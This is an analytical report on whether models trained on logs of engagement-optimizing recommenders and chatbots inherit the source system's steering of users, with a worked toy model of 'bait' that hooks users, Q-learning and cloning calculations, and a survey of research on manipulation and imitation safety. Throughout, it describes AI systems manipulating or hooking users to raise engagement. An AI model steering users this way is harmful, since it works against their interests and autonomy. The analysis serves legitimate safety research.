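# Do models trained on logs from engagement optimizers inherit their steering?

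## What the question means and the terms it needs

A recommender system is the software that picks what each user of a music, video or shopping service sees next. Suppose a company tunes one so that as many users as possible come back within the month, and then replaces it with a new model. The engineers train the new model on the old system's records, only to predict the next item from everything a user has seen so far. Return visits are not part of that task, but the old system was tuned to pick items that brought users back. If some of those items worked by changing what users wanted, the new model has learned to predict them too. Does it then influence users as the old system did, and if so, how? The same question applies to chatbots, since a company that tunes one for long conversations or daily use also collects transcripts, and can train the next chatbot on them.

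Both halves of the example have real counterparts. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a podcast recommender at Spotify that scores each show by multiplying the predicted chance that a user who sees it will try it by the predicted number of days, out of 60, on which a user who has tried it will listen. A show that one user in twenty would try and then play on 12 days scores 0.6, so it ranks above a show that one in ten would try and then play on 3 days, which scores 0.3. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender at Pinterest that favors items a user is likely to save and come back to.

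*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich et al., 2026) reports a similar replacement in a live experiment at Yandex Music, where a single model took over from a production system with more than 15 candidate generators and separate ranking stages. Part of the new model learned to predict items in the service's records that users had received well. Unlike the model in the example, it also has a part that sets the final order, which learned to reproduce the scores of a larger ranking model. Lipkina and colleagues argue that next-item prediction alone misses preferences that a production ranker captures. A model trained only to predict the next item is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because nothing in its training refers to engagement.

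### Logs and the models that learn from them

An engagement optimizer is a system whose training or selection favored more clicks, watch time, conversation length or return visits over many interactions. Its logs record the context, the system's action (what it showed or said), and what the user did next. For a chatbot, the context is the conversation so far and the action is the reply.

A policy here is a rule that gives each action a probability in each context, written π(a | x). The logging policy is the one that chose the logged actions. Douglas, Persson and Provost define it in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) as the policy that served recommendations while the data accumulated, and note that other authors call it the behavior policy.

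Logs are lopsided evidence. They hold the user's reaction to the item the system showed and nothing about the items it might have shown, and they contain too much of whatever the system favored, as Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. The standard formula for such data, which they use, gives each record the probability

p(x) · π(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

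for a context x, an action a and a reaction r. The logging policy enters only through the middle factor. Contexts come from a fixed distribution p(x), whatever the system showed yesterday. That may do well enough for a week of fashion recommendations, but it assumes away the thing at issue, since a system that changes its users also changes the contexts it will meet later.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the fuller description, in which the next state depends on the current state and the action taken. Under that description, the old feed affects the logs both through the items it picked and through the kind of users its earlier picks had produced.

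The horizon is the number of future steps a learner counts when it scores an action. With horizon H, the score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. A one-step learner counts only r₁.

Behavior cloning is supervised training to predict the logged action from the logged context, with no reward. For recommendation histories, *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) gives the next-item loss as

L = − Σ_users Σ_t log p(i_{t+1} | i₁, …, i_t),

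where i_t is the t-th item in a user's history. Clicks and watch times do not enter. Whether minimizing this loss amounts to cloning the recommender depends on what the engineers put into the history. If it holds everything the system showed, the model learns the system's choices. If the targets include only items that users liked, as at Yandex Music, then a reward has come in by the back door, because the items that fell flat have dropped out.

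Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) uses the same kind of fixed logs to find the policy that would earn the most total reward, without new interaction with users. Cloning succeeds when it reproduces the logged behavior, but Levine and colleagues stress that the whole point of offline RL is to behave differently from the logs, and presumably better. Return conditioning falls between the two. The model still learns to predict logged actions, but it also receives as input the total reward that followed, so an operator can later ask for the actions that go with a high total.

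In this report, the student is the model trained on the logs, and the source is the system whose actions the logs record.

### Steering

Steering means choosing actions that change the user's later preferences, beliefs or habits in a way that raises the system's measured success. The definition is deliberately broad. Spotify's podcast score grew out of earlier work at the company, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, that was based on the hypothesis that recommendations serve listeners in the long run by helping them form habits around particular shows. If that hypothesis is right, the podcast recommender steers, even when listeners are delighted with their new habits.

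Manipulation is narrower than steering. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The definition of steering used here keeps the link to what the system's training rewards but does not require covertness or harm, because logs can show that users changed and that engagement rose, but rarely show what users understood or whether the change was bad for them.

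Any claim that a system changed someone also needs a baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed had the system done nothing. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a recommender that shows random items as a stand-in for having no recommender. Neither baseline is neutral, because a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all could serve as well, and a system that steers relative to one baseline may not steer relative to another.

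### What a student could take over

At a minimum, a student can inherit the source's actions. Suppose the old feed put celebrity quarrels at the top on Friday nights because that brought people back on Saturday. A student that also puts them there has copied an action, and it may keep doing so even for a user who finds quarrels boring.

A model could separately learn how the source adapts to each user. For example, the old feed may have shown everyone one quarrel, then shown more to users who lingered and gone back to music for the rest. This rule maps a user's history to the next item, so a model that reads whole histories can learn it from examples. The model could then adapt to each new user the way the source would have, even if that user never appeared in the logs.

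A student that acquired an aim of its own would inherit more than one that only copied behavior. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when we can understand it as planning how its behavior affects some objective, and they add that they are claiming nothing about minds. One test they discuss is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behavior adapts. Suppose quarrels begin to drive users away and documentaries begin to bring them back. A student that has only copied the Friday quarrels will keep showing them, while one that aims to bring users back will switch to documentaries, provided it can observe the new effects.

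A copied rule can look like an aim in this test, because a rule such as "drop whatever users ignore" also responds to some changes. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a change that never occurred while the source was producing the logs. The difference matters in practice because copied actions become outdated as the catalogue changes, whereas a system with an aim could find new ways to achieve it.

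### Why a one-step loss does not settle the matter

The new feed's loss scores only its prediction of the next item, but the feed can still learn behavior that serves longer-term goals, because the choices it learns to predict may come from long planning. A program trained only to guess a chess master's next move will learn moves whose benefit comes ten moves later. Similarly, the cloning loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match those of the logging policy in every context, whatever that policy's horizon. Carroll and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that a system can pick up manipulative behavior by imitating data that contains it, so the whole training setup has to be examined, not just the objective.

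Selection outside the training run can also lengthen a model's reach. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. They gave a simple predictor two random targets, and the best guess for each was zero. Guessing above 0.5 on one target immediately lowered accuracy slightly, but it made the other target vary less at the next step, which reduced later error.

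Learners trained with ordinary gradient training did not exploit this opening. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the loss was unchanged, the learners could now exploit the opening at high rates. A company that retrains its feed every month and keeps whichever version brings back the most users is running a slow selection process of the same general kind. Because Krueger and colleagues built the opening into the experiment, it shows only that such a process can undo short-sightedness. How strongly commercial retraining pushes in that direction would have to be measured separately.

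Even a learner that looks only one step ahead may influence people in ways they would not welcome. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but loses the user's trust later. A one-step system therefore has an incentive to use clickbait that a system with a longer horizon lacks. Other kinds of influence take several steps to carry out or to produce a reward, so the incentive to use them appears only as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

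### Inheritance and relearning

If the student steers, the old system may or may not be the cause. Inheritance is steering in the student that would be absent or weaker if a system that does not steer had produced the logs. Relearning is steering that the student works out from the logged rewards, whoever produced the logs. For example, if bait clearly raises reward with certain users, a reward-seeking student can learn this even from the logs of a recommender that picked items at random. A developer can look for logs from a different source to address inheritance, but this does little against relearning, which requires changing the reward or the way the student pursues it.

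Inheritance also includes errors in how the student models users, in addition to copying. The student may represent a taste that the source created as one the users always had.

The comparison that would tell inheritance from relearning is easy to describe. Take one learning method and train it twice, on logs of equal size, once from a source that steers and once from a source that does not. Let both students loose on fresh users, assigned at random, for many steps. Let M measure how much further each student moves users, in the direction that raises engagement, than the non-steering source itself does. Then

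relearning = M(student of the non-steering source),

inheritance = M(student of the steering source) − M(student of the non-steering source).

The run has to be long, since a few steps may show nothing but the cost of an influence that pays off later.

The non-steering source used for comparison must also be chosen carefully. If a feed never showed bait, nobody could learn from its logs that bait works. Levine and colleagues note that a learner confined to fixed data may be unable to discover rewards the data never illustrate. A model trained on those logs would then appear free of steering merely because it lacked information. A source that shows everything at random is a fairer control.

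A partial version of this design exists in public data. Saito and colleagues released logs from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that ran two recommendation policies side by side for a week in November 2019. One policy picked items at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often the more likely it seems to be the best, based on clicks so far. In the campaign covering all items, users clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of those chosen by Thompson sampling.

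The data are paired logs from one platform, including logs from a random policy. The platform drew the policy afresh for each impression, so users did not spend a stretch of time under one policy, and the reward is a single click. Researchers can use the data to study what a student model learns about clicks, but can learn very little from them about whether the model would change people.

### A toy world

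A small invented example makes these distinctions exact. A user is either "new" or "hooked", and at each step the system shows either useful content or bait. The payoffs are units of engagement and do not measure how much the user benefits.

| Action | Payoff with a new user | Payoff with a hooked user | User at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful content | 1 | 0.9 | New |
| Bait | 0.2 | 1.5 | Hooked |

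Bait is a poor thing to show a new user and the best thing to show a hooked one. Whether it makes a good opening depends on the horizon. Start from a new user, and let the system play as well as it can after its first move:

- With a horizon of one, useful content earns 1 and bait earns 0.2.
- With a horizon of two, opening with useful content earns 1 + 1 = 2, and opening with bait earns 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7.
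- With a horizon of three, opening with useful content earns 3, and opening with bait earns 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.2.

With three or more steps, hooking the user therefore earns more than showing only useful content. Over ten steps, useful content throughout earns 10, while bait throughout earns 0.2 + 9 × 1.5 = 13.7, the most any policy can get.

The structure resembles an example in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure earns −100 because Bob dislikes it, and each later one earns 100 because he now believes the theories. As in the structure here, influence becomes worthwhile from the third step. If the system stops, Bob returns to his old views, just as a hooked user becomes new again after seeing useful content.

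After the first step in the toy world, a user is hooked exactly when the previous item was bait. A student can therefore determine the user's state if its input includes that item, but otherwise has to rely on averages.

The all-bait policy can serve as the steering source, and a coin flip between the two items as the non-steering source. The coin flip also hooks people, about half the time, but its choices don't depend on the payoff. It earns an average of 8.7 over ten steps, less than useful content alone. Its logs contain both items shown to both kinds of user. In the all-bait logs, nine out of ten records come from hooked users, and useful content never appears.

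## Theory: what copying an optimizer's actions carries over

Behavior cloning is the plainest way to build a new feed from an old one's logs, and a short calculation gives the best it can do. Let z be everything the student receives as input, such as a user's recent history. Let u be anything else that affected the source's choice, such as the user's age or a stored estimate of how likely the user is to leave. Among the logged records with a given z, let p(a | z) be the share in which the source chose action a, and let q(a | z) be the probability that the student gives to that action. The student's average loss on those records is

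− Σ_a p(a | z) log q(a | z) = − Σ_a p(a | z) log p(a | z) + Σ_a p(a | z) log [p(a | z) / q(a | z)].

The first term on the right does not depend on the student. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training therefore ends at

q*(a | z) = p(a | z) = Σ_u p(u | z) · π(a | z, u).

The ideal clone is the logging policy averaged over any information the student doesn't observe. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the target of cloning the same way. If the student observes everything the logging policy did, there is nothing to average over, and the clone is the logging policy itself, regardless of its horizon.

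### A clone in the toy world

Suppose that in the toy world of bait and useful content the source shows bait 90% of the time, to new and hooked users alike. The ideal clone does the same. It opens with bait for nine new users out of ten, although bait earns only 0.2 from a new user and useful content earns 1. The expected payoff at the first step is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

From the second step on, the user is hooked with probability 0.9, and the expected payoff per step is

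0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 1.324.

Over ten steps, the clone collects 0.28 + 9 × 1.324, or about 12.2, in engagement. A system that always took the higher immediate payoff would keep showing a new user useful content and collect 10. The clone collects more engagement, even though it was trained without payoff data, because the source's choices reflect the later engagement that hooked users produce.

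A clone of the coin-flip source shows bait half the time and earns 8.7, just as the source does. Movement, M, is the share of users hooked after the first step. The clone of the coin flip hooks no more users than the coin flip itself, so relearning is zero. The clone of the steering source hooks 90% of users, compared with 50% for the clone of the coin flip, so inheritance is 40 percentage points. Relearning is always zero in pure cloning because the clone has no rewards to learn from.

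These figures assume that the clone samples from its probabilities. If an operator instead always shows the item the clone rates most likely, 90% bait becomes 100% bait and earns 13.7. In the same way, a clone of a source that showed bait 51% of the time would show only bait. A clone can therefore steer more strongly than its source even if it has only learned to copy what the source did.

### How mistakes add up

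Real students have limited logs and fall short of the ideal. The classic worry is that small errors snowball. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. It assumes that the source always picks the same action in the same context, that the student guesses this action wrongly with probability ε, and that each step pays at most 1. Over H steps the student then earns less than the source by at most about

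min{H, εH²}.

The square arises because an error can occur at any of the H steps and can take the student into situations the source never met, which can spoil all the later steps. With ε at 1%, the possible loss is about 10% over ten steps and 100% over a hundred.

A feed would come close to this worst case if one badly chosen item made a user close the account. In the toy world, the effect of a mistake lasts only two steps. Suppose a clone of the all-bait source mistakenly shows a hooked user something useful. It loses 0.6 immediately and another 1.3 at the next step, when it shows bait to a user who is new again. After that, the user is hooked again. Each mistake loses at most 1.9, however long the run, so the total loss grows in proportion to H rather than H².

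The quadratic bound also counts errors one step at a time, which turns out to matter. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss used above and compared whole histories. Until the first disagreement, a history in which the source chooses and one in which the student chooses are the same history. The chance of disagreeing somewhere along the way is therefore the same in both, and the student's drift into unfamiliar territory adds no extra penalty. For a source that does not randomize, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the student's shortfall is at most

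8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where R is the largest total payoff a history can have, n is the number of complete histories in the logs, and |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent.

The formula is independent of the horizon H only under three conditions. First, the student must be able to represent the source's policy. Second, the total payoff must stay bounded as histories get longer. If every step can contribute as much as 1, then R equals H and the loss grows linearly with H. Third, the student must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because otherwise |Π| grows with H.

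Engagement optimizers often randomize to explore, and Foster and colleagues find a weaker result for sources that do. The error shrinks only as 1/√n, and a student may need on the order of H² histories when the reward at each step can be as high as 1. It needs only about H histories if no single action changes the long-run reward by much.

Their analysis also implies that a well-trained clone changes people almost exactly as its source did, regardless of reward, provided that the new users resemble the old ones. Whether or not the source randomizes, the squared Hellinger distance between the student's histories and the source's is at most 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n. That distance limits how far the two can differ in the probability of any event, including the event that a user ends up hooked. For example, if a student could represent a million policies and learned from 100,000 histories, with δ set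 at 5%, its share of hooked users would differ from the source's by less than 2 percentage points, for histories of any length.

The guarantee fails if the student cannot represent the source's policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases in which some available model is close to the source over whole histories. Training on the logarithmic loss still picks a different model, whose squared distance from the source grows in proportion to H. They also prove that, in general, no objective that adds up step-by-step losses can avoid this growth. Their examples of a poor fit include two that are ordinary for a company replacing a feed: a small student learning from a large teacher, and a student that sees only the present state learning from a source that uses the full history.

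Experiments agree with the theory on both counts. When Foster and colleagues cloned controllers for a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. It did grow in a task of closing nested brackets, where longer sequences require a more complicated policy. The growth can be worse in robotics, where *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as fast as 2^H. Mistakes presumably destabilize users less easily than robots, but only measurements on users could show how quickly a feed's mistakes compound.

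The error bounds measure lost payoff, so they don't guarantee that a clone's mistakes make it steer less. They also average only over situations in the logs. In the logs of the all-bait source, users never see a useful item. If the student's input includes the previous item, its training doesn't determine what it does after a useful one, so its choice there depends on how the network happens to generalize. An auditor who began every test session with neutral content could see a feed very different from the one ordinary users get.

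### When the source sees more than the student

A missing input can change who gets steered. Suppose half of all users have a weakness for bait, and the old feed had a flag marking them, perhaps based on purchases in another app. It showed bait 90% of the time to flagged users and 10% of the time to the rest. If the new feed is an ideal clone but does not receive the flag, it opens with bait 50% of the time for both groups, so flagged users get less than before and the others get more.

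What happens next depends on the clone's memory. In the logs, nine in ten users whose first item was bait had the flag. The clone has learned this pattern, so after one item of bait it shows bait again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But in use, the clone chooses the first item at random, so that item carries no information about the user. If users' reactions don't reveal the flag, half of all users, selected by chance, end up in a stream that is 90% bait, and the other half in one that is 10% bait. The total amount of bait is the same as under the old feed, but half of it goes to users who saw little bait under the old feed.

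This failure is well known in robotics, where researchers call it latching. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied it in a game with five levers, one of them correct. The source knew which one and usually pulled it. The clone saw only the pulls and a noisy signal of right or wrong. In some settings the clone kept repeating its first, random choice, which was right one time in five. When that choice was wrong, the clone stuck with it even after 2,000 pulls' worth of signals against it. In other settings it found the correct lever, and a slight change in the noise could change the outcome. Cloning worked over a wider range of settings when the source made more mistakes, because a past pull was then weaker evidence of which lever was correct.

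Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the source could see. Giving the clones the last five steps of history made them worse. History didn't have this effect under DAgger, a method that lets the student act and then records what the source would have done in the same situations. A company that still has its old recommender could do the same by running the new feed's sessions through the old system. The new model would then copy the old one more accurately, including its steering.

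*Shaking the foundations* (2021) traces the problem to hidden factors that influence both the actions and what follows them, and notes that the problem does not arise without such factors. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a purer example, in which the agents that produced the logs open a padlock on the first try because they have the code. The clone trained on those logs sets the digits that never vary, guesses the rest, and carries on as though the lock had opened. No amount of logs would help, because they never show an agent searching for a code.

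A clone may also pick up patterns that its source never chose. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers logged actions altered by disturbances that neither the source nor the clone observes. In its airline pricing example, unrecorded operating costs shift the prices that managers meant to set. The clone then learns the source's averaged policy plus any part of the disturbance that can be predicted from the history. In a feed, an unrecorded sales campaign could alter the logged actions in the same way. The new feed would reproduce traces of the campaign, which an investigator might mistake for the old optimizer's steering.

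### Habits, adaptation and plans

If z holds a user's whole history, the ideal clone can copy adaptive strategies as well as fixed habits, because a strategy like "show one quarrel and follow up if the user lingers" is a pattern of actions given histories. Whether networks learn such patterns from finite logs is an empirical question. The most ambitious test copied an entire learning algorithm.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) treats a learning program's next action as a function of all its past observations, actions and rewards. The method records programs learning many tasks, from their first attempts onward, and trains a network with an ordinary behavior cloning loss to predict each next action from a long stretch of the record. Engineers then freeze the network and run it on a new task, where its own actions and rewards gradually fill its input.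 *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025), which builds on the method, says such networks can solve tasks absent from their training without any change to their weights, but only if the training excerpts span several attempts at a task. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) extends the approach to tasks with continuous actions.

For a feed, the counterpart would be logs that follow each user over many sessions, including the user's reactions, while the source was still learning what kept that user coming back. A student trained on these logs could learn to find out what works on a new user and then do more of it, whereas one trained on single sessions would more likely learn fixed habits. The student trained on the long logs might even pass the test described earlier by switching from quarrels to documentaries once quarrels started to drive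 people away. Its behavior would then look like that of a system optimizing for return visits, even though rewards were only in its input and never in its loss.

A source that already has good information about its users passes on less of this. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) argues, for robots and videogames, that models trained to copy a demonstrator who lacks information generalize better to new tasks, because that demonstrator has to explore, while a fully informed one goes straight to the solution. By the same logic, an old feed with a rich profile of every user would mostly pass on its conclusions, while a feed that started with no information about its users would also pass on its method of learning about them.

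More recent evidence comes from language-model agents. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one at command-line tasks, and varied how much of each recorded session it learned from. When trained on roughly the first 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of each session, the model succeeded in 78 attempts, including 61 in which it ran into a problem and recovered. With 12,000 tokens, it succeeded in 111, including 82 recoveries. This shows that an imitating model can recover from errors, but recoveries made up about three quarters of the successes in both cases, so the longer records seem to have improved the model overall rather than its recovery specifically. At 16,000 tokens, successes leveled off and successful runs grew longer, which Dang and colleagues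 interpret as excessive persistence.

A network can learn the results of another system's planning without planning ahead itself. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict how the chess engine Stockfish, which searches ahead, would evaluate moves. The network did no searching when it played, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. Its training data were much richer than a feed's logs, however, because they included values for moves and not just the move the engine chose. The experiment shows that a network that learned one position at a time can play far-sighted chess, but it doesn't show how much of a recommender's foresight would carry over in the same way.

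### Does one-step training keep a system short-sighted?

Some AI alignment researchers have hoped that one-step training would prevent dangerous long-range plans. The system would learn only to take actions that a supervisor approves of at the time, so it would gain nothing by setting up a later payoff.

The trouble is that the approval has to come from somewhere. To train a system that is any use, the supervisor must score each action by where it is likely to lead. Write M(s, a) for the score of action a in state s, and γ for the weight given to the next step relative to this one. Then the reward

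R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max_{a′} M(s′, a′)

makes M exactly the long-run value of each action under the best policy. Every one-step setup therefore has a far-sighted twin with the same best behavior. In the toy world with three steps to go, the long-run values for a new user are 3 for useful content and 3.2 for bait. Hand those two numbers to a one-step learner as if they were immediate rewards, and it will choose bait.

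Defenders of one-step training can accept all this and still prefer it, because a small error in a reward can produce absurd results when a system pursues that reward over many steps. For example, a boat-racing program went round in circles collecting points. A person approving each move would have rejected the circling, regardless of the score. However, a supervisor who judges actions by imagining their consequences may be swayed by what they imagine. If a program writes a novel one paragraph at a time, a supervisor who previews the later chapters to grade the first paragraph also reads any propaganda in those chapters.

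The defense mostly does not apply to students of an engagement optimizer, because no person approves the individual actions. The student is scored on how closely it matches the source, and the source learned from engagement over many steps, so the student also copies the results of any error in the engagement reward. This conclusion is about the student's actions and holds whether or not the student has any aim.

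Imitation does have the advantage that training doesn't reward a clone for influencing people. Its loss depends on how closely its output matches the source's, not on the output's effects. If the clone manipulates users, that is because the source did. But the clone doesn't have the aim of bringing users back, so it keeps even those habits of the source that fail to do so, which a system with that aim would drop.

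### Could a clone plan for itself?

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggests that a flexible model that favors simple explanations may learn to predict a planner by planning itself. It is unlikely to reproduce the original process exactly, and it might lose some of the original's limits. For example, the source might plan only a certain number of steps ahead, while the copy has no such bound. Krueger's main example is the imitation of people, but he says theAI risk comes from long-horizon planning in the source, so the argument also covers engagement optimizers. He is quite uncertain about it, and allows that the errors may prove harmless or that engineers could choose models that are unable to plan.

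Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to this argument and five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They are concerned with human extinction, and they assume the imitated actor is a person. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be conspicuously bad at imitating humans. They answer Krueger by arguing that a predictor has to fit all of its data. Even very thorough human effort looks nothing like unlimited optimization, so a model that failed to distinguish the two would predict worse, and training would correct it.

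In the toy world, this reply works if the catalogue contained bait while the source was running, but not otherwise. A source that plans two steps ahead always shows new users useful content, because over two steps useful content scores 2 and bait scores 1.7. A student that had learned to plan three steps ahead would open with bait, which scores 3.2 over three steps against 3 for useful content, so the first record in the logs would be evidence against it. If the catalogue had contained no bait, planners with either horizon would have made the same choices, and the logs would be the same for both. If bait were added later, the two-step planner would ignore it. The three-step planner would use it, provided the student had learned elsewhere what bait does to people, as a model trained on much of the internet might have. Its steering would then be new, since its source did not steer.

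Another of the six arguments is that a system able to simulate someone's reasoning about means and ends must be able to reason that way itself, and might do so for its own purposes. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal as input, and that someone must then carry out the plan. Neither condition creates a danger in a predictor of human behavior. A feed differs on the second point because it shows the item it predicts, so any plan it computes to imitate its source gets carried out. The plan's goal would still be the source's goal, or whatever stand-in best predicts the source's choices.

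The argument that imitation is safe assumes that the imitated system is safe, and an engagement optimizer is not. Cohen and Hutter see the danger in reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which engineers train to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat these systems more strictly than imitators. A model that imitates a long-term planner belongs to both groups. If their reasoning about accuracy is right, the model will probably not develop goals beyond its source's, and it will steer users about as much as its source did.

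## Theory: what learning from logged rewards adds

Unlike a clone, a student trained on the logged rewards can depart from the source wherever other actions earned higher rewards. It might therefore drop the source's steering, but it might also learn that steering increases reward. The toy world is small enough to work out what each kind of learner does.

### One-step learners in the toy world

As before, useful content earns 1 from a new user and 0.9 from a hooked one, while bait earns 0.2 from a new user and 1.5 from a hooked one. Whatever the user's state, the steering source shows bait 90% of the time and the coin flip shows it 50% of the time. So from the second step on, hooked users account for 90% of the steering source's records and 50% of the coin flip's.

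A one-step learner that observes the user's state picks the content with the higher immediate reward. For new users this is useful content (1, versus 0.2 for bait), and for hooked users it is bait (1.5, versus 0.9 for useful content). The source of the logs doesn't change these choices, because the rewards in each state are the same. If all users start out new, the learner never hooks anyone, because it shows them only useful content.

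In a real replacement, though, the new model takes over the old feed's users. This learner keeps every user who is already hooked on bait, which means 90% of users if it replaces the steering source and half if it replaces the coin flip. The model is identical in both cases, so the difference comes from how the old feed affected its users. A trial on newly registered accounts would miss this effect.

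A one-step learner that cannot see the state has only overall averages to go on. If a share h of the records comes from hooked users, the averages are

bait: 1.5h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.2 + 1.3h,

useful content: 0.9h + 1(1 − h) = 1 − 0.1h.

Bait has the higher average reward once h passes 4/7, about 57%. In the steering source's logs, bait averages 1.37 and useful content 0.91, so a student trained on them shows everyone bait. In the coin flip's logs, the averages are 0.85 and 0.95, so the student shows everyone useful content. The steering source hooked 90% of new users, and its student hooks all of them. The student thus inherits the steering even though it copied no actions and counted only one step of reward.

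Retraining on the student's own logs would not undo this. Once everyone is hooked, bait earns 1.5 and an occasional trial of useful content earns 0.9. In the other case, everyone is new, so useful content earns 1 and an occasional trial of bait earns 0.2. Both students would therefore continue to look right on fresh data indefinitely.

### How the source shapes the averages

The averages in the steering source's logs are accurate for the users that source produced, but they mislead because a different feed would have produced different users. A source that adapts to its users also introduces confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both which action the source chooses and how well that action does.

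Suppose the source shows bait to hooked users 90% of the time and to new users 10% of the time. In the long run, half of all users are hooked, just as under the coin flip. Nine in ten records of bait come from hooked users, so its average reward is 1.37. Useful content goes mostly to new users, and its average reward is 0.99. A learner that cannot see which users are hooked therefore picks bait, whereas it would have picked useful content if trained on the coin flip's logs.

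If the source stored the probability with which it chose each item, engineers can apply a standard correction for confounding: they divide each record's weight by that probability, so that rarely chosen items count for more. In this example, the corrected averages are 0.85 and 0.95, and the learner goes back to useful content. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*, describe this weighting as the main tool of one-step methods for recommendation logs. They object that the corrected estimates can be very noisy and that one-step methods ignore how a user's state depends on earlier recommendations.

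The toy world supports their second objection. The source that shows everyone bait 90% of the time uses the same probability for hooked and new users, so the weighting changes nothing and the averages stay at 1.37 and 0.91. A developer could apply the correction perfectly and still train a model that inherits the steering. An input that reveals the user's state would help. The previous item does this in the toy world, but no single previous item reveals a real user's state.

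### Counting later rewards

Offline RL also counts what comes after the next click. A common version, Q-learning, estimates a long-run value Q for each action in each context from the rule

Q(x, a) = r + γ · max_{a′} Q(x′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next context, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ at zero this is a one-step learner.

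Starting from a new user, showing useful content forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), and showing bait forever is worth 0.2 + 1.5γ/(1 − γ). Bait is worth more when γ exceeds 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. At γ = 0.9, bait is worth 13.7 and useful content 10. Both sources' logs contain both items shown to both kinds of user, so with enough data a learner that sees the state relearns the same conclusion from either source's logs.

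If the learner cannot observe the state, it cannot tell contexts apart, so it assigns the same value to the next step whichever item it shows now. The discounted term then cancels when the learner compares items, and it ranks them by average immediate payoff, as the one-step learner does. A long horizon can lead the learner to relearn steering only if it can observe how its actions affect people.

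| Learner | Trained on the steering source's logs | Trained on the coin flip's logs | Steering of new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Bait for 90% of users | Bait for 50% of users | Inherited |
| One-step, sees the state | Useful content for new users, bait for hooked ones | The same | None |
| One-step, cannot see the state | Bait for everyone | Useful content for everyone | Inherited |
| Offline RL (discount 0.9), sees the state | Bait for everyone | Bait for everyone | Relearned |
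| Offline RL (discount 0.9), cannot see the state | Bait for everyone | Useful content for everyone | Inherited |

### Why offline learners stay close to the source

These results assume logs that show every action in every situation. But a shop's catalogue may hold tens of thousands of items, and any one user has seen only a handful. Levine and colleagues explain that such gaps are dangerous for Q-learning because the rule above uses the value of the best next action, including actions the source never took. The logs provide no data to check the network's estimates for those actions, and taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. A system that interacts with users would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but a student trained only on logs carries the error into its next estimates. In a simulated running task, the student's score rose and then collapsed with further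 training, and adding data did not generally prevent this.

Practical methods therefore keep the student close to the logging policy. The crudest way is a support constraint, which rules out any action that the source chose with a probability below a threshold δ. The steering source shows useful content with a probability of 10%, so the constraint has no effect when δ is 5%, but when δ is 20% it rules out useful content and the student can show only bait.

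Levine and colleagues still consider a support constraint better in principle than matching the source's whole distribution, because it lets the student concentrate on a good action that the source rarely took. Their example is a corridor in which the source nearly always steps away from the goal. A student limited to actions the source took finds the best route, while one that must match the source's proportions does not. By the same reasoning, a support constraint with a low threshold should preserve less steering than a constraint on proportions.

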